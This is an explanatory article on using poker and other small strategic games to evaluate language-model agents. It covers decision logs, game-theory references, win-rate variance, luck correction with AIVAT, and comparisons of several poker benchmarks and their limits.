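# Using poker and other strategic games to examine how language-model agents decide

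## Poker, language-model agents and the idea of a diagnostic game

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on cards they keep hidden from one another. Researchers have long used it to test game-playing programs, and they now use it to test language-model agents, which are language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that take actions in a task instead of only answering questions. Researchers usually measure how much the agent wins. In 2025 and 2026, several groups went further by logging each of the agent's decisions and comparing them with quantities that anyone can compute from the rules of the game.

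Two hands show what the log adds. In both, the pot holds 100 chips, all the cards have been dealt, and the opponent bets 50. The player can fold and give up the pot, or call and risk 50 chips to win 150. The player has a middling pair, which beats a bluff but loses to anything else.

In one hand the opponent bluffs often, so the pair is ahead 40% of the time. Calling earns 0.4 × 150 − 0.6 × 50 = 30 chips on average. The player calls, the opponent shows a stronger hand, and the player loses 50. In the other hand the opponent rarely bluffs and the pair is ahead only 10% of the time, so calling loses 30 chips on average. The player calls anyway, but this time the opponent is bluffing, and the player wins 150.

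A list of results would show −50 for the sound call and +150 for the poor one. A log of the two decisions would show the same pot, bet and action for both, but an expected value of +30 for the sound call and −30 for the poor one. If, before the poor call, someone had also asked the player to estimate the chance of winning, the log would narrow down the fault. A player who answered "40%" misjudged the opponent, while one who answered "10%" judged the opponent correctly but called anyway. Both mistakes lose the same number of chips on average, but they need different fixes.

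In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) criticize task-success scores in general because they cannot separate a sound decision from a lucky one. In poker, luck averages out over enough hands, and a player who keeps making poor calls will end up behind. But the total doesn't show which decisions lost the chips or why.

### What a test of an agent records

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to play a game. At each turn, a program describes the situation in words, the model replies, a parser picks the chosen action out of the reply, and the game engine carries it out. Kingston and colleagues therefore define the agent as a model placed in a game through a fixed interface. That interface, together with any memory, tools and rules for retrying a bad reply, is commonly called the harness. Anthropic points out in its engineering guide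 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. In poker, for example, if a parser reads "I would fold to a raise" as a raise, the model appears to have made a reckless decision.

The oldest way to test a language model is to give it a static set of questions with fixed answers and measure the percentage it gets right. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) list two familiar problems with such sets in *Game Arena*, a report on a platform where models play one another at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. Strong models approach the maximum score, after which the set no longer distinguishes them, and the questions can leak into training data. PokerBench is a question set about poker, with 11,000 scenarios and solutions from game theory. But each scenario stands alone, whereas in a real hand a raise changes what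 the opponent does next, and so changes the player's next decision.

An outcome score measures only the end result, such as games won, chips won or tasks completed. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For many purposes this is the right thing to check, and the agent's fluent text cannot affect the score.

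A decision trace is a record of one decision node, meaning one point at which the agent must choose. It contains what the agent saw, the legal actions, the reasons and beliefs the agent gave, the action it took, and some computed quantities for comparison. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, held a ten and a three, wrote that the hand was weak and that folding was best, and then raised. This contradiction is visible only in the trace, because a chip count would record only what the raise won or lost.

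### The rules of two poker games

Much of this research uses a version of poker far smaller than any played in a casino. The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised it around 1950 so that he could analyse it completely. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, he argued that computation was the obstacle to analysing poker mathematically, and not, as people generally thought, the psychology of bluffing. He therefore shrank the game until the calculations became manageable.

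Kuhn poker has two players and three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the original and usually jack, queen and king today. Each player puts an ante of one chip into the pot and draws one card. Nobody sees the third card. The first player either checks, which passes the turn without betting, or bets one chip. After a check, the second player may check or bet one chip. Whoever faces a bet can fold, losing the ante, or call by matching it. There are no raises, so a hand can play out in only five ways.

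| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | higher card wins 1 chip |
| checks | bets | folds | second player wins 1 chip |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 chips |
| bets | folds | | first player wins 1 chip |
| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 chips |

With six possible deals, that makes thirty possible hands in all.

Texas Hold'em, the most popular form of real poker, uses the full deck of 52 cards. Two players post forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, and everyone receives two private cards. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up three shared cards (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each stage. Players may fold, check, call, bet or raise. If more than one player remains after the last round, they show their cards, and the player with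 the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared cards wins the pot. In limit Hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet. In no-limit Hold'em, a player can bet any amount up to all the chips in front of them. Most poker research on language models uses the two-player game, called heads-up.

### The quantities behind a decision

Poker is a game of imperfect information, meaning that part of the state is hidden from each player, whereas chess players both see the whole board. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the queen knows that the opponent has the jack or the king, and before any betting the two are equally likely. The player cannot choose a different strategy for each card, because they cannot tell which one the opponent holds.

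In both calls described earlier, the caller pays 50 chips into a pot that will then hold 200, so the call breaks even if it wins 25% of the time. That threshold is the pot odds. The hand's equity is its expected share of the pot when the cards are turned face up, which is 40% against the frequent bluffer and 10% against the cautious opponent. Comparing equity with pot odds is enough to decide a call on the river, when no more cards or bets can follow. Models can easily get this wrong. In another of the logged hands from Dai and colleagues, GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be weak and preferred to fold, although a calculator put the hand's equity at about 60%.

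Equity always depends on an assumption about what the opponent holds, and the opponent's betting is evidence about that. For example, two opponents might each reach the river 180 times, with a strong hand in 90 cases and a worthless missed draw in the other 90. Both bet every strong hand. One bluffs often and also bets 60 of the missed draws, so 60 of that player's 150 bets (40%) are bluffs. The other is more cautious and bets only 10 of them, so 10 of 100 bets (10%) are bluffs. The chance of a missed draw is therefore 50% for either opponent before the bet, but 40% for the first and 10% for the second after it. This revised figure is the posterior, the probability of a hidden state after using Bayes' rule to account for the observed actions. Researchers can compare it with the agent's stated belief, the probability the agent gives when asked.

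A best response is the action with the highest expected value given a belief about the hidden cards and later play. Here, it is to call if the posterior probability of a bluff is 40% and to fold if it is 10%. Regret is how much lower an action's expected value is than that of the best available action. Folding is worth zero, since chips already in the pot are gone either way, so the call at 10% has a regret of 30 chips. The call at 40% has a regret of zero, even though it lost. Folding against the frequent bluffer would have had a regret of 30 chips, even when the opponent had the strong hand and the fold saved 50 chips.

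Now suppose neither player knows the other's habits. If the opponent bluffs with 30 of the 90 missed draws, 30 of the 120 bets are bluffs, exactly 25%, and calling and folding are worth the same. If the caller calls two times in three, a bluff wins the 100-chip pot a third of the time and loses 50 chips otherwise. Bluffs then average zero, so the opponent gains nothing by bluffing more or less. If the caller may only call or fold, these two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In symbols, U₁(s₁\*, s₂\*) ≥ U₁(s₁, s₂\*) for every other strategy s₁, where U₁ is the first player's expected payoff and stars mark the equilibrium strategies. The same condition holds for the second player. Poker players call this style game-theory-optimal, or GTO.

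Kuhn found every equilibrium of the three-card game. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which includes betting with the jack, the lowest card, one time in three after a check. The first player has a range of equilibrium strategies and loses an average of an eighteenth of a chip per hand at equilibrium. Because equilibrium play includes bluffing, an agent that bluffs with the jack has not necessarily made a mistake.

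However, equilibrium play can differ from the best response to a particular opponent. Against the cautious opponent, a caller who sticks to the equilibrium still calls two bets in three and loses an average of 30 chips per call, while a caller who knew how this opponent played would fold every time. A researcher who grades decisions therefore has to state whether the standard is equilibrium play or the best response to the actual opponent.

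### From playing to win to playing to diagnose

In 1965, the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, interprets the comparison as a claim about method, that chess is familiar and fairly simple to experiment on but can yield knowledge about more complicated systems. In practice, the best-known results were victories by systems built for particular games, and their builders treated beating strong humans as proof of success. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list Deep Blue at chess; AlphaGo at Go; Libratus and Pluribus, which played poker better than top professionals; and Cicero, which reached human level at the negotiation game Diplomacy.

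The diagnostic aim is different and does not require the agent to win. Specialised programs already play strong poker, so a language model is not needed for that. Researchers now also use the methods behind champion programs to compute reference answers for checking other players' decisions. One such method is CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium by reducing regret over many rounds of simulated play. A language-model agent that steadily loses to CFR+ can be more informative than one that breaks even, provided researchers can tell from the log where the losses come from.

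*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the proposal most clearly. It presents a framework that logs an agent's own reasons, its beliefs about opponents and an outside audit of both. The paper argues that most work with games looks at performance and offers little insight into how a model represents strategies, opponents or uncertainty. It proposes using strategic games as "controlled diagnostic environments", in which researchers log decision traces and audit them against "objective reference signals". It uses poker only as a testbed. The work was partly motivated by Alpha Arena, a live trading environment in which models' explanations often diverged from their trades. An observer can notice that kind of mismatch in a market, but there is no correct trade to check the decision against.

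*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes several other recent evaluations that track decisions and reasoning because outcome measures can hide differences in how agents reason and act. Even Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, whose platform is meant to rank models, want future summaries to be diagnostic and not to reduce performance to "a single opaque score".

The proposal relies on games having known rules, computable references and repeatable situations. Because the rules are known, the researcher can list every legal action and payoff, and can see the cards that the agent cannot. In an office or a hospital, by contrast, people can argue afterwards about what the options were. Kingston and colleagues also run their solver on the same implementation of the game that the agent plays, so a gap between the two cannot come from slight differences in the rules.

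Auditing a log of an agent's decisions requires a computable reference to compare them with, and the quality of that reference varies a great deal with the game. Kuhn poker has 12 distinct situations that a player can face, counting both seats. Liar's Dice with one die each, the largest of the five games that Kingston and colleagues use, has 24,576. At that scale, CFR+ gets so close to an equilibrium that even a perfect opponent could exploit the computed strategies by at most 0.013% of a game's largest payoff. Dai and colleagues found that CFR+ required too much computation for limit Hold'em, so they used Deep CFR, which estimates the regrets with a neural network. The signals that Wang and colleagues use in Hold'em include pot odds, estimates of equity, and the ratio of a player's remaining chips to the pot. These are enough to catch an agent that misstates its odds, but they often cannot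 settle whether a call on the flop was right, because that depends on two more cards and several more bets. The reference tends to be weaker the closer a game comes to real poker. Whether a fault found in a card game also appears in other settings is a separate question.

Repeatable situations let researchers hold the luck of the deal constant. Dai and colleagues played 50 games from fixed random seeds, then replayed them with the seats switched. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did the same with sequences of 100 hands, so that each model played both sides of every deal. But once two models act differently, their hands diverge and they soon face different decisions. For a strict comparison, the researcher has to present a single decision node again, word for word or with one detail changed. This is easy with a saved game and close to impossible with a negotiation or a trading day.

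## What win rates and benchmark scores can and cannot show

Poker players measure results by win rate, the number of big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100). Win rate is an attractive score for language-model agents because counting chips is objective and needs no judge. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues preferred results to judges' opinions because human and model judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to reward long or flattering answers. Win rate also weights each part of the game by how much it affects the chips won or lost, so evaluators don't have to decide beforehand whether bluffing matters more than arithmetic.

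When models play one another, the test also gets harder as they improve, but +20 bb/100 against one set of opponents may mean something quite different from +20 against another. A strong, fixed opponent avoids this problem. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program that approximates an equilibrium. GPT-4 lost 136.2 bb/100, while GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 bb/100. We can see the large improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 without reading either model's reasoning.

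### How many hands it takes

Suppose a player's result in a single hand has a standard deviation of σ big blinds. If the hands are independent, the average over n hands has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Multiplying by 100 gives the standard error of the win rate, which is roughly how far the measured rate tends to fall from the true one:

SE = 100σ / √n

By convention, a win rate counts as different from zero if it is at least two standard errors away. For a win rate of w big blinds per 100 hands and a standard deviation of σ big blinds per hand, that requires at least (200σ/w)² hands. With an assumed σ of 10 and a professional's win rate of 5, this comes to 160,000 hands. The requirement is proportional to σ², so cutting σ to a third would reduce it to about 18,000 hands.

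These figures are somewhat optimistic. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand in heads-up no-limit Hold'em, which raises the required number of hands from 160,000 to about 270,000. A player whose true edge is exactly 5 bb/100 will measure below 5 half the time, so a test of the minimum length will miss the edge half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many hands.

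If the standard deviation is 10 big blinds per hand, the standard error of a win rate is 32 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) after 1,000 hands, 14 after 5,000 and 2.4 after 180,000. Most differences between good players are smaller than 14 bb/100. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by more than 9 bb/100, which professionals consider a huge margin, but Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

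### Taking out the luck

The simplest remedy for luck in the cards is duplicate deals, where two models replay the same cards with the seats switched, as in Game Arena. Suppose one model holds kings against the other's aces and loses 100 big blinds. If the other model also loses 100 with the kings, the two results cancel. If it loses only 30, the remaining difference of 70 comes from how the models played, not from who received the aces.

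The gain from duplication depends on the correlation ρ between a model's results in the two playings. If each result has variance σ², their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Duplication is therefore no better than playing two independent hands if ρ is zero, and it removes all the luck if ρ is −1. At −0.5, it halves the number of hands needed for the same precision. In practice some luck always remains, since the two playings soon diverge.

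AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, estimates how lucky each event in a hand was and removes that amount from the result. Before the match, the evaluator fixes a value function, which estimates what each situation is worth to the player. This function can come from a solver's games against itself. For every card dealt, the evaluator takes the average value over all the cards that could have come, subtracts the value after the card that did come, and adds the difference to the player's result.

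For example, if a player and an opponent have each put in 100 big blinds and the player has an 80% chance of winning on the last card, the player's expected result is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 big blinds. If the player loses, the correction is 60 − (−100) = 160, and the corrected result is −100 + 160 = 60. If the player wins, the correction is 60 − 100 = −40, and the corrected result is again 60, so the luck of the last card no longer affects it.

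A poor value function does not bias the result. Suppose the evaluator wrongly values the winning cards at 80 and the losing ones at −50, for an average of 54. The corrected result is now 74 after a win and 4 after a loss. Some luck remains in the score, but the average is still 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 4 = 60. Burch and colleagues prove that this holds in general, since each correction averages zero whatever values the evaluator assigns.

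AIVAT applies the same correction to the actions of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. If a program bluffs one time in three in some situation, its decision to bluff is a chance event with known odds, like the deal of a card. The last step is to average the result over every hand the program might have held, weighted by how likely it was to play each hand that way. The evaluator can do this because the opponent could not see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were.

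In a million hands of no-limit Hold'em, correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation from 26.0 to 21.3 chips, and full AIVAT reduced it to 8.1. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing one player's strategy. GTO Wizard AI can supply the exact probabilities of its actions, but a language model reached through a company's interface usually cannot. When two such models play each other, an evaluator can correct only for the cards, which would save about a third of the hands. Duplicate deals and a very large sample are a sensible substitute for full AIVAT.

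AIVAT can reverse the sign of a result. Over 10,000 hands against professionals, the program Pluribus lost 7 bb/100 in chips, with a standard error of 8.8. The AIVAT estimate was a win of 4.8 bb/100, with a standard error of 2.5. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, accept that conclusion but use the same hands to show how the method can go wrong. When they fitted the value function to those hands, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other fitted functions, they could make each player appear to have won significantly or lost significantly. AIVAT's guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes the value function before seeing the data.

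### The opponent is part of the score

In Game Arena, ten models each played 20,000 hands against every other model. The total of 900,000 hands is enough to make luck a minor problem for most of the ranking.

| Model | Win rate (bb/100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 |
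| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 |

GPT-5.2 beat all nine opponents, so its first place is secure within this field. The other rankings are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on how much each model won from GPT-5 mini. The ten win rates add up to zero, apart from rounding, and GPT-5 mini accounts for about two-thirds of the four losing models' combined losses. It did worse than a player who folded every hand, who would lose at most 75 bb/100 (half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other).

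Grok 4 benefited most visibly. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. When an opponent opened with a raise, Grok 4 raised again 57% of the time, far more often than any other model, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its success mainly to exploiting weaker opponents this way. The models also don't fall into a consistent order from strong to weak, since GPT-5 mini finished last but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

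Every model lost in the GTO Wizard Benchmark. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting did best, at −16 bb/100, and GPT-5.4 followed at −17.8, but the scores are too close to rank the two models. Grok 4, which placed third in Game Arena, lost 60 bb/100 with a standard deviation of 15.1, so it did about as badly as a simple program that always folds, which lost 64.6. Only three models appear in both tests under the same or nearly the same name, and Grok 4 ranked first of the three in Game Arena and last in the GTO Wizard Benchmark.

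| | Game Arena | GTO Wizard Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | nine other language models | one near-equilibrium program |
| Hands per model | 180,000 | 5,000 |
| Starting stack | 100 big blinds | 200 big blinds |
| Earlier hands in the prompt | up to 99, with both players' cards revealed | none |
| Instructions | play GTO, but exploit the opponent's habits | choose a valid action and give reasons |
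| Correction for luck | duplicate deals | AIVAT |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 |

Neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so the reason for Grok 4's fall is uncertain. The most likely explanation is the opponent, because constant re-raising wins chips from players who fold too much or call too loosely, and a near-equilibrium opponent does neither. Deeper stacks also mean that each misjudged raise loses more chips, and without a history Grok 4 could not identify habits to exploit in its opponent. Noise may also have contributed, since the gap between Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is about two standard deviations in the GTO Wizard Benchmark, and their intervals in Game Arena overlap.

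Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a benchmark from December 2025, changed the format more drastically, with 17 models playing 20,000 hands at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 again came first, but the cautious Gemini 3 Flash came third, compared with sixth in Game Arena. This makes sense because a player who always folds loses up to 0.75 big blinds per hand at a table of two, but only about 0.15 at a table of ten, where each player posts the blinds less often. Careful players also gain from Vals AI's other rules, which let chips carry over between hands, allowed no one to buy back in, and ranked models partly by how long they survived.

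Testing an agent against a near-equilibrium opponent removes the effect of weak players, but it misses some mistakes. Provost and colleagues distinguish mistakes that lose expected value against perfect play from mistakes of frequency, where a player picks reasonable actions in the wrong proportions. Their benchmark measures only the first kind. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who picks at random, although anyone who noticed the habit would win every round. Similarly, in the earlier river example, a caller facing exactly 25% bluffs earns the same by always calling as by calling two times in three. An opponent who adapts could easily beat the player who always calls, but GTO Wizard AI does not adapt.

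GPT-5.3 re-raised before the flop with only its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold to those raises. Provost and colleagues think current models are likely to be highly exploitable for this reason, but their scores do not measure exploitability. A model might improve from −16 to nearly zero and still be easy to exploit.

Newer models have come closer to breaking even. In May 2026, the leaderboard on Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* listed losses equivalent to 13.2 bb/100 for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Claude Opus 4.7. Slumbot, a specialised program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, loses 19.4 to the same opponent. GPT-5.5 lost only 5.7 when it played with a harness called PokerSkill. PokerSkill's rules without a language model lost 13.2, the same as GPT-5.5 alone. The harness can therefore matter as much as the choice of model,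 and a leaderboard entry is hard to interpret unless it lists both.

### Several skills in one number

Even a precise win rate against a well-chosen opponent reflects many abilities at once. Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) tried to separate them in *Poker Arena*. They had seven models play 50 tournaments of 20 hands each and scored every model from 0 to 1 on nine axes.

| Axis | Basis of the score |
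|---|---|
| Bet sizing | closeness of bet sizes to a solver's |
| Bluffing | success, intent and timing of bets with weak hands |
| Opponent reading | differences in play between opponents, and specific remarks about them |
| Composure | steadiness after unlucky losses |
| Adaptability | changes of strategy, weighted by improvement in profit |
| Prediction | accuracy about hand type and equity, and use of terms for ranges of hands |
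| Mixing | variety of actions in similar situations |
| Factual accuracy | correct statements about cards, draws and pot odds |
| Position | adjustment to the seat at the table |

To score bet sizing, the researchers sort a model's bets into seven size bands and compare the proportion in each band with a solver's. The score is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences, so differences that add up to 0.50 give a score of 0.75. Code alone computes the scores for seven of the axes, while bluffing and opponent reading also need model judges to assess the written reasoning.

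Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips (15,730) and finished first in 14 of the 50 tournaments, but ranked fifth of seven on the average of the nine axes. Grok 4 had the highest average and came second in chips. Singla and colleagues conclude that single-score leaderboards "systematically misrank" models.

The evidence for that is thin. Grok 4 ranked first with an average score of 0.614 and Claude ranked fifth with 0.575, a gap of less than 0.04. The rank correlation between average score and chips won was 0.571, with p = 0.18. With only seven models, that result is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. A thousand hands is also very few for no-limit poker. Claude's lead in chips and Kimi K2's heavy loss are statistically distinguishable from zero, but the paper calls the middle of the table a statistical tie.

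Another problem is that the researchers give all nine axes equal weight when averaging them, although nothing suggests that composure and bet sizing matter equally in poker. All seven models scored within 0.024 of one another on composure and on adaptability, so those two axes hardly affect the ranking. Scores differ most on bluffing, opponent reading and position, and two of these depend on model judges. The bluffing judge was GPT-5.4 mini, which is from the same family as one of the contestants, although the researchers state that it came from an outside family.

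Grok 4's top score for bluffing, 0.83, is based on six bluffs, while the researchers' threshold for full confidence is 20. If one opponent had called instead of folding, the score would have dropped to about 0.76. The axes are also not entirely separate from results, since a bluff counts as successful when everyone folds. And because the prediction axis gives credit for poker vocabulary, a model can raise its score there, but not its chip count, by sounding knowledgeable.

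A profile is still useful if its scores are kept separate. Kimi K2 scored 0.36 on bet sizing and 0.26 on position, so someone trying to improve it could start with those two skills. Claude's total of 15,730 chips doesn't show which skills to improve. The researchers suggest that Claude won because it had no serious weakness, but three of the other models had more even profiles, so this explanation needs more support.

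Simpler counts of behaviour do not explain win rates either. In Game Arena, GPT-5.2 voluntarily put chips into the pot in 96% of hands and GPT-5 mini did so in 90%, yet their win rates differ by more than 140 big blinds per 100 hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that the difference arises after the flop, where situations are too varied for a few percentages to describe.

### Question sets with solved answers

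Fixed questions give every model the same decisions, which avoids the luck of the deal, and they cost far less to run. *PokerBench*, by Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, has 1,000 situations from before the flop and 10,000 from after it, each labelled with a solver's preferred action. A model's score is the percentage of its actions that match the solver's. A stricter score also requires the bet size to match.

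The choice of questions strongly affects the score. Most starting hands in six-player poker are folds, so a model that always folded would have scored close to 90% on a natural sample. The researchers therefore balanced the set, with about a quarter of the answers each for folding, calling, checking, and betting or raising. They also kept only situations where the solver chooses one action more than half the time. This gives each question a single answer, but it removes many of the decisions where a good player has to mix actions. It can also penalise harmless choices. If an equilibrium strategy bets 60% of the time and checks 40%, both actions have the same expected value against an equilibrium opponent, but a model that checks is marked wrong.

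There is some evidence that the score tracks playing strength. Zhuang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on similar questions and saved it at three stages, when it scored 59%, 66% and 78% on the strict measure. In matches of 50,000 hands, the higher-scoring version won every time, by 25 to 51 bb/100. But all three versions came from the same training run, so the result may not extend to models that differ in other ways.

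The best version then played GPT-4, which had scored only 54%, and lost by 22.2 bb/100. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 kept making an unorthodox bet that solvers rarely use, so the smaller model had not learned to respond to it. This is plausible because the training questions assume sound play on both sides. However, the match lasted only 1,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, the standard error is 32 bb/100, so the loss could easily be luck and is weak evidence that PokerBench ranks the two models wrongly.

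A more basic issue is whether the percentage measures a single poker skill. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what people take it to measure. *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, a Stanford course project by Sattiraju, examined this by giving all 11,000 questions to seven models. GPT-5 mini scored highest, with 59.9%. The same model finished last in Game Arena, although the other contestants differed.

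Sattiraju used item-response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αⱼ(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability, βⱼ is the question's difficulty, and αⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If poker skill is a single thing, one θ per model should predict its answers well. Sattiraju fitted versions with one to fifteen abilities per model, hid some of the answers, and checked how well each version predicted them. One ability worked best.

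That seems to be only weak evidence for a single score, because seven models are too few to reveal extra abilities without guidance. Sattiraju then grouped the questions by the correct action, by a rule-based list of skills, or by both, before estimating a separate ability for each model in each group. All of these versions predicted the hidden answers better than a single ability did. Randomly shuffled skill labels produced about half the improvement of the real ones, so part of the gain came from having more groups, but the real labels predicted the answers better than every shuffle.

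The improvement is less impressive than it looks because most of it comes from starting with a bad baseline. The average log-likelihood of a hidden answer (higher is better) was −0.883 with a single ability and −0.547 with the most detailed grouping. Giving every answer a 50% chance of being correct would score −0.693, which is better than the single-ability baseline but worse than grouping by the correct action alone, which scored −0.600.

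But these groups may reflect habits more than skills. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the highest estimated ability of any model on questions where calling was correct, and the lowest on questions where folding, checking or betting was correct. Sattiraju attributes this to indiscriminate calling. The model's overall accuracy was 27%, about what a player would get by giving the same answer every time. A high score on one type of question can therefore come from a bias that leads to wrong answers on the other types.

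Marking answers right or wrong also treats all errors alike. Folding a hand that would have earned a tenth of a big blind counts the same as calling a bet for a whole stack with a worthless hand. Sattiraju proposes scoring each answer by its regret, which is the expected value it gives up compared with the best action. But PokerBench does not include the expected values of the alternatives, so someone would first have to solve the 11,000 situations again.

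## Setting up the game and recording each decision

An evaluator first has to choose a game. Computed references for judging decisions get weaker as the game gets closer to real poker. When players can talk freely, nobody has a formula for what they should say or believe.

### Choosing a game

Kingston and colleagues start with Kuhn poker and add four other small games that test different things. Leduc poker has six cards in three ranks. Each player gets one card, and the dealer turns up a shared card between two rounds of betting, so players must reassess their hands. In Liar's Dice, each player rolls a die in secret, and they take turns making higher claims about the two dice until one challenges the other. A hand can last 13 moves, and every claim is new evidence about the hidden die. In Goofspiel, both players bid cards at the same time. A predictable bidder is easy to beat, so good play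 is partly random. In Dark Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's pieces, and they must give something up to find out where the opponent has played.

| Game | What a researcher can compute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | a near-exact equilibrium, and the probability of each of 2 hidden cards | shared cards, later betting rounds, bet sizes |
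| Leduc poker | the same, for 936 situations and 3 hidden ranks | choice of bet size |
| Liar's Dice, one die each | the same, for 24,576 situations and 6 die faces | any luck after the first roll |
| Goofspiel, four cards | the same, for 162 situations and up to 4 hidden bids | luck |
| Dark Hex, 2 × 2 board | the same, for 134 situations and 4 hidden cells | luck, and nearly all variety |
| No-limit Hold'em | exact pot odds, and equity under an assumption about the opponent's cards | an exact best action in most situations |
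| Chess | legal moves, and an engine's estimate of who is winning | hidden information and luck |
| Werewolf | each player's true role, the votes and the winner | a correct answer for what to say or believe |

A game can also be too small. Goofspiel and Dark Hex have no shuffled deck, so an agent that always gives its most likely reply plays nearly the same game each time against a fixed opponent. In 14 of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent that Kingston and colleagues ran, the agent never saw two different prompts from the same seat with the same legal actions, so nobody could tell whether it was responding to the game or repeating itself. On the 2 × 2 Dark Hex board, the computed strategy also preferred the same action in every state, so it was not a mistake for an agent to never vary its move.

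Full two-player no-limit Hold'em, by contrast, is far too large to solve. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, put its game tree at more than 10¹⁶⁴ nodes. Chess is also far too large to solve, but specialised engines judge its positions very well. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues converted the engine Stockfish's evaluations into winning chances and found that language models stay roughly level in the opening and separate in the middle of the game. This method shows where the bad moves occur, but because both players see the whole board, chess cannot show whether a bad move came from a mistaken belief about something hidden.

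Werewolf is the closest of these games to ordinary social life. In Game Arena's version, eight players hold secret roles. Two are werewolves, and the others try to identify them through open discussion and votes. The researcher knows every role and can check whether an accusation was true, but not whether it was reasonable at the time. Judging whether it was reasonable would require knowing how likely a werewolf and a villager would each be to make each remark. Kingston and colleagues describe an audit by Gao and others that used a hand-written model of belief in place of an exact posterior. The agents acted on that model's top-ranked target about 21% of the time, but a mismatch could come from an error in either the agent or the hand-written model.

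Some economic games have an exact answer that does not depend on the opponents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding what the item is worth to you is best whatever the others do. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) uses auctions of this kind because every bid can be scored without estimating what the other bidders will do. For the same reason, these auctions cannot test whether an agent judges its opponents well.

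A reasonable plan is to look for faults in an agent's play in Leduc poker or Liar's Dice, where the best strategy can be computed almost exactly, and then check whether the same faults appear in Hold'em.

### Choosing the opponents

An opponent that follows a simple, fixed rule shows whether an agent can notice a habit and exploit it. Kingston and colleagues use four opponents, one of which always bets. They also wrote an adaptive program that counts its opponent's actions and adjusts. This program won 0.14 chips per hand against the player who always bets in its first 100 hands of Kuhn poker, and 0.34 after that. It lost 0.04 per hand throughout against an equilibrium player, because there was nothing to exploit. Measuring learning therefore requires an opponent with a weakness.

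An equilibrium opponent is better for testing beliefs, since the researcher knows exactly how often it bluffs. Suppose an agent in Kuhn poker holds the queen, checks and faces a bet. An equilibrium opponent always bets the king and bets the jack one time in three, so the probability that it holds the king is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 75%. If the opponent always bets, the bet reveals nothing about its card, and the probability stays at 50%. Kingston and colleagues compare beliefs with the equilibrium posterior whoever the opponent is. An agent that worked out the always-bet rule and correctly answered 50% would therefore be scored as wrong by 25 percentage points. Since the rule is known, an evaluator could also compute the true posterior for that opponent and publish both scores.

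The other two opponents are a player trained through self-play and then frozen, and a program that uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's cards and plays a best response. The trained player has habits that nobody designed, so including it shows whether a result depends on the opponent following a designed strategy. The Bayesian program exploits an agent whose bets reveal its cards. In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, however, it fell back on a preset strategy at every decision, so those games effectively had three kinds of opponent.

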